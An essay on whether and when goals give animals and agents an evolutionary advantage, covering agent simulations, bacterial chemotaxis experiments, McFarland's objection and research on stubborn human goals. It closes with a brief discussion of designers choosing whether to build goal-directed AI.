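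Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both neural networks with short lists of rules, in which each rule applies to the extent that the earlier ones don't. With evolution and learning, these populations lasted 202 steps longer than the neural ones. Even with learning alone, they lasted 74 steps longer than neural populations that had both. Whether agents used rule lists or neural networks mattered about three times as much as whether they inherited anything from their ancestors, so comparing agents of different formats could easily give the wrong answer about goals.

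These experiments ran each design in a separate world, so no agent with goals ever took food from an agent without them. The experiments measured how well a population survives hunger and predators.

### Goals that make themselves unnecessary

Inherited goals became less important in Ackley and Littman's long runs. In early generations, the genes for evaluating nearby food were much the same in all agents, while the genes for the starting weights of the action network varied. An agent that didn't rate being near food as good would not have learned to approach it. Later the pattern reversed, as agents were born with a tendency to approach food and the genes for evaluating it began to vary. In a related effect that Ackley and Littman called shielding, selection no longer removes bad evaluations if an agent's inborn reactions are good enough.

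This is a form of the Baldwin effect, in which something animals once had to learn becomes innate, even though they don't pass on what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had already shown with a simpler model how this can happen. A network has 20 connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of settings is useful. Genes fix some of the connections and leave the rest open, and the network makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. If ten are open and the other ten are correctly fixed, it has a 62 percent chance of finding the useful combination. Networks with more correct genes find it sooner and have more offspring, so the correct settings gradually become innate. Without guessing, a network with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, and the full combination never evolved.

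Hinton and Nowlan supplied their networks with a test of success, but animals have to evolve one. As long as the correct response stays the same, such a test may be most useful while the animals' inborn responses are still poor. Agents with goals could then outcompete agents without them and have descendants that no longer need those goals. The descendants would still need them if learning were very easy because, as Mitchell and Forrest point out, there would then be little pressure to make the response innate.

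### Three worlds with different winners

Ackley and Littman's agents had an easy way to evolve good goals. Their evaluation networks received the agent's own health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, made the task harder by removing these inputs. They also compared several kinds of agent in several worlds.

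Each world has 16 numbered states and four actions, and taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Arriving in a state changes the agent's fitness by 1, 0 or −1. The agent receives the state's number in binary but no information about how much fitness it has gained.

Batali and Grundy tried three ways of choosing an action. The first kind of agent has a network that maps the state directly to a reaction. The second gives each available action a score and usually takes the one with the highest. The third predicts the state each action would lead to, and an evaluator rates the predicted states. Each kind has a version that learns and one that doesn't. In the learning versions of the first two kinds, an inherited evaluator rates the state the agent has reached, and that rating trains the reactions or the action scores. In the third kind, learning improves the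 predictions.

Batali and Grundy evolved populations of 60 agents and repeated each simulation ten times. The table gives average fitness after 200 generations for learning agents that met every state 500 times.

| What the agent uses | Count-flip world | Mod-inc world | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reactions | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Reactions trained by an evaluator | 0.627 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
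| Inherited scores for actions | 0.771 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| Scores trained by an evaluator | 0.616 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| Inherited predictions and an evaluator | 0.534 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Learned predictions and an evaluator | 0.479 | 0.294 | 0.545 |

The agents in the last two rows come closest to having an explicit goal that guides each choice. Changing only their evaluator could immediately change which predicted state they preferred, and therefore what they did. These agents had the lowest fitness in two of the three worlds, likely in part because the extra network added about 35 percent more weights that had to evolve. The winners in those two worlds inherited scores for their actions and had no mechanism for evaluating results. Those scores resemble the preferences that Spurrett thinks could have evolved before beliefs.

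An evaluator clearly helped only in small-world, where it raised the fitness of reacting agents from 0.441 to 0.632. Batali and Grundy explain this by comparing how hard it is to specify which states are good with how hard it is to specify what to do. In small-world every fourth state is good, a pattern that a network can pick up easily because the last two binary digits of a good state's number are both zero. The best action in each state follows a more complicated pattern, so it is easier for evolution to supply an evaluation of the states and leave each agent to learn how to reach the good ones. In count-flip the best actions are fairly easy to specify, and in mod-inc the good states are hard to specify.

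This experiment meets two conditions of a fair test that the earlier one did not. It uses several environments, and it accounts for one disadvantage of learning, since an agent's mistakes while it learns reduce its fitness. But the environments never change. Fixed reactions have 200 generations to evolve to suit the same conditions, and nothing happens like the snowfall that made Schulz's table of reactions out of date. The results show that goals don't always give agents an advantage, but they probably underestimate how often goals do.

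Even in small-world, learning worked best alongside inherited reactions. When Batali and Grundy gave agents of the first kind random action networks at birth, the agents were less fit, although their evaluators were about as accurate as before.

The evaluators that selection produced were also inaccurate in useful ways. One agent's learning rule could only treat a result as a success or a failure, and its evaluator counted reaching state 14 as a success, although that state is neutral. From state 12, the agent could not reach any good state, and two of the four actions led to a bad one. An evaluator that counted only good states as successes would have rated all four actions as failures, and the agent might have ended up in the bad state. Because this evaluator overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there instead. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly argued that the best values for an animal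 with limited understanding may differ from fitness.

Inaccurate goals can also do harm. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), agents decided whether and when to reproduce. When they learned from rewards based on energy, they lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Making mating itself rewarding solved the problem. Rivals with no goals and a fixed tendency to mate would presumably have replaced the agents that cared only about energy.

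### Purposive behaviour in very small networks

Watson (2005), in *The Elementary Nature of Purposive Behavior*, evolved both the structure and the weights of the networks that controlled his agents' movement. The networks could have different numbers of sensory, hidden and memory units. Hidden units combine signals between the sensors and the motors, and memory units carry information from one step to the next. Watson concluded that minimal structures can display purposiveness and intentionality as psychologists and philosophers have defined them.

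A network with just one hidden unit and one memory unit could behave purposively. If an agent controlled by it sensed food on its left and then lost the signal, the memory unit could keep the agent turning left until the signal came back. This is more than a fixed reaction to the present stimulus, but the memory might hold only a direction to turn in, which doesn't specify food. To find out whether the memory unit held a goal, an experimenter would have to alter it and see whether the agent then pursued something else or looked for the same food in the wrong place. If very small networks can behave purposively, such behaviour could have evolved early and easily, with or without an explicit goal.

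### Bacteria that can steer and bacteria that can't

Bacteria with a goal can compete against bacteria without one in the same flask. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It steers by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. Biologists can delete a gene from its signalling system to get a mutant that swims but can't steer. The mutant still spends resources on its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, which account for most of the resources used in moving. Competition between the two strains therefore tests the value of steering separately from that of swimming.

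In 2020 Bin Ni, Victor Sourjik and colleagues reported that *E. coli* gains a reproductive advantage from following nutrient gradients, and that the bacteria invest more in swimming when their food is poor, which is when this advantage is larger. Following gradients also helped in cultures that started out uniform, apparently because the bacteria create their own gradients as they consume nutrients and excrete substances that other cells can use.

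Even a small advantage can decide which type of cell prevails. If the cells that steer multiply 1 percent faster per generation, they will outnumber the others by 2.7 to 1 after 100 generations and by about 145 to 1 after 500, starting from equal numbers. But if constant mixing destroys every gradient, the cells have nothing to steer by, and making the proteins for steering only slows their growth. If the cells that can't steer then multiplied 1 percent faster, they would outnumber the others by the same ratios.

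The bacterial experiments are a fairer comparison than the simulations, but they test a more modest kind of goal. The bacterium steers with the help of integral feedback that returns its receptors to their resting activity, and that feedback doesn't specify food. The mutant also has goals in the broad sense, since it still regulates its own chemistry. The experiments support the claim that directed movement beats undirected movement where there are gradients to follow, but they don't show whether an animal that represents food would outcompete one that only steers towards it.

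### McFarland's objection

David McFarland, the biologist who denied that even people have goals, thought that selection should work against animals that pursue a goal to completion. The drawbacks of an activity and the benefits of the alternatives change while an animal is doing it. An animal that carries on until it reaches its goal ignores these changes.

For example, suppose a bird sees a tree with fruit worth 60 units of energy, ten minutes away. Flying uses 2 units a minute, so the trip would gain it 40 units. After four minutes, a headwind raises the energy needed to 8 units a minute. The remaining six minutes will now take 48 units, which leaves a gain of only 12. The bird is now passing a sheltered bush with 20 units of fruit that it could reach using 2 units, a gain of 18. After subtracting the 8 units it has already used and can't get back, the bird ends up 4 units better off if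 it keeps to its goal and 10 units better off if it switches to the bush.

A simple goal mechanism would make the mistake worse. If a difference-reducing process detects that the wind is slowing the bird down, it makes the bird fly harder to overcome the disturbance. In this case, the persistence that philosophers took as a mark of goal-directedness makes the bird lose energy.

McFarland's alternative is an animal that continually weighs all its options and does whatever is best at that moment. Such an animal would often look as if it had a goal, even though no inner state commits it to reaching one. In calm air, the tree is worth 40 units when the bird sets off and 48 after four minutes, because less of the flight remains. The closer the bird gets, the better an alternative has to be to draw it away. The bird will also usually get back on course after a gust of wind, since the tree is still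 its best option.

McFarland's claim that people's belief in their own goals is an evolved delusion seems inconsistent with his rejection of mental representations. He could have made the more modest claim that people may have beliefs and other mental states, but constantly weigh their options as the bird does and only describe the result in terms of goals. Selection might favour such descriptions because they let others know quickly what to expect. For example, a man who says he is going to the market is easier to cooperate with than one who lists the current value of everything he might do.

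McFarland's argument is strong against goals that control an animal until it reaches them, but weaker against goals in general. To compare the tree with the bush, the bird needs some measure of the fruit's value. If that measure fell after the fruit made the bird ill, and the bird then avoided both plants, it would have a desire-like state that ranks outcomes. Abel and Ho count such a ranking as a form of goal, so McFarland's ideal animal may have explicit goals even though it has no fixed target.

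He also treats weighing the options as if it took no time or attention. Suppose that the bird loses 1 unit of these each time it weighs its options, and that switching is worthwhile on one trip in ten, when it gains 6 units. If the bird weighed its options every minute on a ten-minute trip, it would lose 10 units and gain 0.6 on average. It would do better to carry on until something obvious changes, such as the wind, and only then reconsider. If that happened only on the trips where switching is worthwhile, the bird would lose 0.1 units per trip on average by reconsidering and still gain 0.6. This bird has a commitment that it can drop, which is closer to what most people mean by a goal.

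### Why it can pay to stick to a goal

People stick to their goals more than they would if they constantly weighed their options. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) review the evidence for this in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* and argue that the tendency is often useful. They define a goal as a mental representation of a desired future outcome that guides sustained behaviour, so their argument is about explicit goals.

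In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterward tended to stay with their choice. They had not yet invested anything in it, so their stubbornness doesn't fit the usual explanation that people hate to waste what they have already spent.

This result is also a problem for McFarland. If people only weighed their options, it shouldn't matter whether they heard about the costs before or after choosing. It did matter, so choosing a goal must change something in a person that affects what she does next. This change could be described as an extra value that people attach to whatever they have chosen, but it would still single out one outcome and make a person favour it because she selected it, so her belief that she has a goal is hardly a delusion.

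In another study, people progressed step by step towards a goal while the experimenters varied its value and the values of the alternatives, so that switching goals was sometimes the better choice. As they progressed, participants paid less and less attention to the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the other goals.

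Holton and colleagues suggest that committing to a goal may be a good way to make decisions, partly because it saves thinking. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day. She also avoids the mental effort of switching between tasks. She can use a rough rule to choose the dish and save detailed planning for the shopping. If the usual shop has no pasta sheets, she may drive to another one instead of cooking something else, since people often stick to a goal while changing how they pursue it. And if she has asked a housemate to buy some of the ingredients, changing her mind would also waste the housemate's time.

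Commitment can also protect people from temptation, because reconsidering a plan can lead to a worse choice when their preferences have shifted temporarily. Psychologists have found that people often prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, but change their minds when the smaller one is close. A common formula divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose the home-made lasagne is worth 10 to someone and a takeaway 6, and *k* is 1 per hour. At noon the takeaway is six hours away and the lasagne eight, so the takeaway's present value is 6/7, or about 0.9, and the lasagne's is 10/9, or about 1.1. At six o'clock, when she is outside the takeaway, the values are 6 and about 3.3. If she weighs her options again then, she will buy the takeaway, although she preferred the lasagne until four o'clock and might well regret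 the change later.

There is fairly little direct evidence that goals suppress temptation. In one study, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a word for something that might tempt them away from it, such as "basketball". This suggests that a goal can make temptations less prominent in someone's mind, but it doesn't show that the person will resist them.

The third reason is that goals motivate agents when there is no immediate reward. A child may spend half an hour building a tower and then happily knock it down. Unlike Minsky's Builder, the child can say what the tower should look like, and finds each step towards it satisfying. The child doesn't need the tower, but may gain skills by building it. Similarly, adults may play football for exercise or company, but once the game starts, the goal of winning, rather than those reasons, helps them decide where to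 kick the ball. Holton and colleagues, who borrow this example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, accept that someone can go on pursuing the immediate goal after the original reasons no longer apply.

These are good explanations of why sticking to a goal might be useful, but the experiments mostly show that people tend to do it, not that it benefits them. In several of the laboratory tasks, people who stuck to their goals gained less reward than they could have. To test the explanations, researchers could vary how hard it is to reconsider and how often temptations appear. Commitment should help when reconsidering is hard or temptations are frequent, and do harm when the alternatives are clear and easy to compare.

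### How far the argument reaches beyond people

Every brain has limited attention and needs time to compare options, so the argument about saving thought could apply to any animal that chooses among several activities. The spider *Portia* has to keep going after it loses sight of its prey, which it could not do if it reconsidered everything at each step using only what it could see. Spurrett's feeding and fleeing modes also save effort, because a feeding animal can ignore many things that would matter in another mode. But neither example requires a mental representation of a future outcome. An animal could get the same benefit from a simple rule to keep doing what it is doing unless something much better appears.

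The argument about temptation may also apply to other animals. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green found in 1972 that pigeons choosing far enough in advance can prefer a large, later food reward to a small, sooner one, but switch to the small reward when it is imminent. The pigeons often took an early option that made the small reward unavailable later. A pigeon could therefore benefit from a lasting commitment. But the apparatus enforced the commitment, so the experiments don't show that pigeons can hold themselves to a goal.

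The argument about motivation applies least widely. Holton and colleagues say that people, unlike other animals, can keep working for many kinds of abstract values, even against their basic needs. Their example is Saint Simeon Stylites, who lived on top of a pillar for 36 years for spiritual reasons. The contrast may be overstated, since young animals of many species play without immediate reward. But it's hard to think of another animal that adopts arbitrary targets so freely. Agreements with others, which make a goal harder to abandon, also matter much more in human life than in the lives of other animals.

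McFarland may therefore be roughly right about many animals but wrong about humans. An animal with a few familiar needs can do well by comparing its options and staying with the current one unless it has a clear reason to switch. Lasting goals are more useful to humans, who plan months ahead, depend on promises and work for results they can't yet perceive.

### Selection by designers

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has discussed whether people will build goal-directed machines because such machines perform better. People want help with their goals, and a machine that searches for ways to reach a goal can find some that nobody had thought of, as AlphaGo did with a famous move in Go. Shah thinks there are good reasons to expect goal-directed machines by default, but he does not think they are inevitable. It may be enough for a person and a machine to pursue a goal together. For example, the person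 could decide each day what needs doing, and the machine could plan only for that day. Natural selection can only favour variants that already leave more descendants, whereas designers can foresee a danger and accept a somewhat less capable machine to avoid it. They are less free to do so if their customers and competitors reward only performance, and their choices then become more like natural selection.
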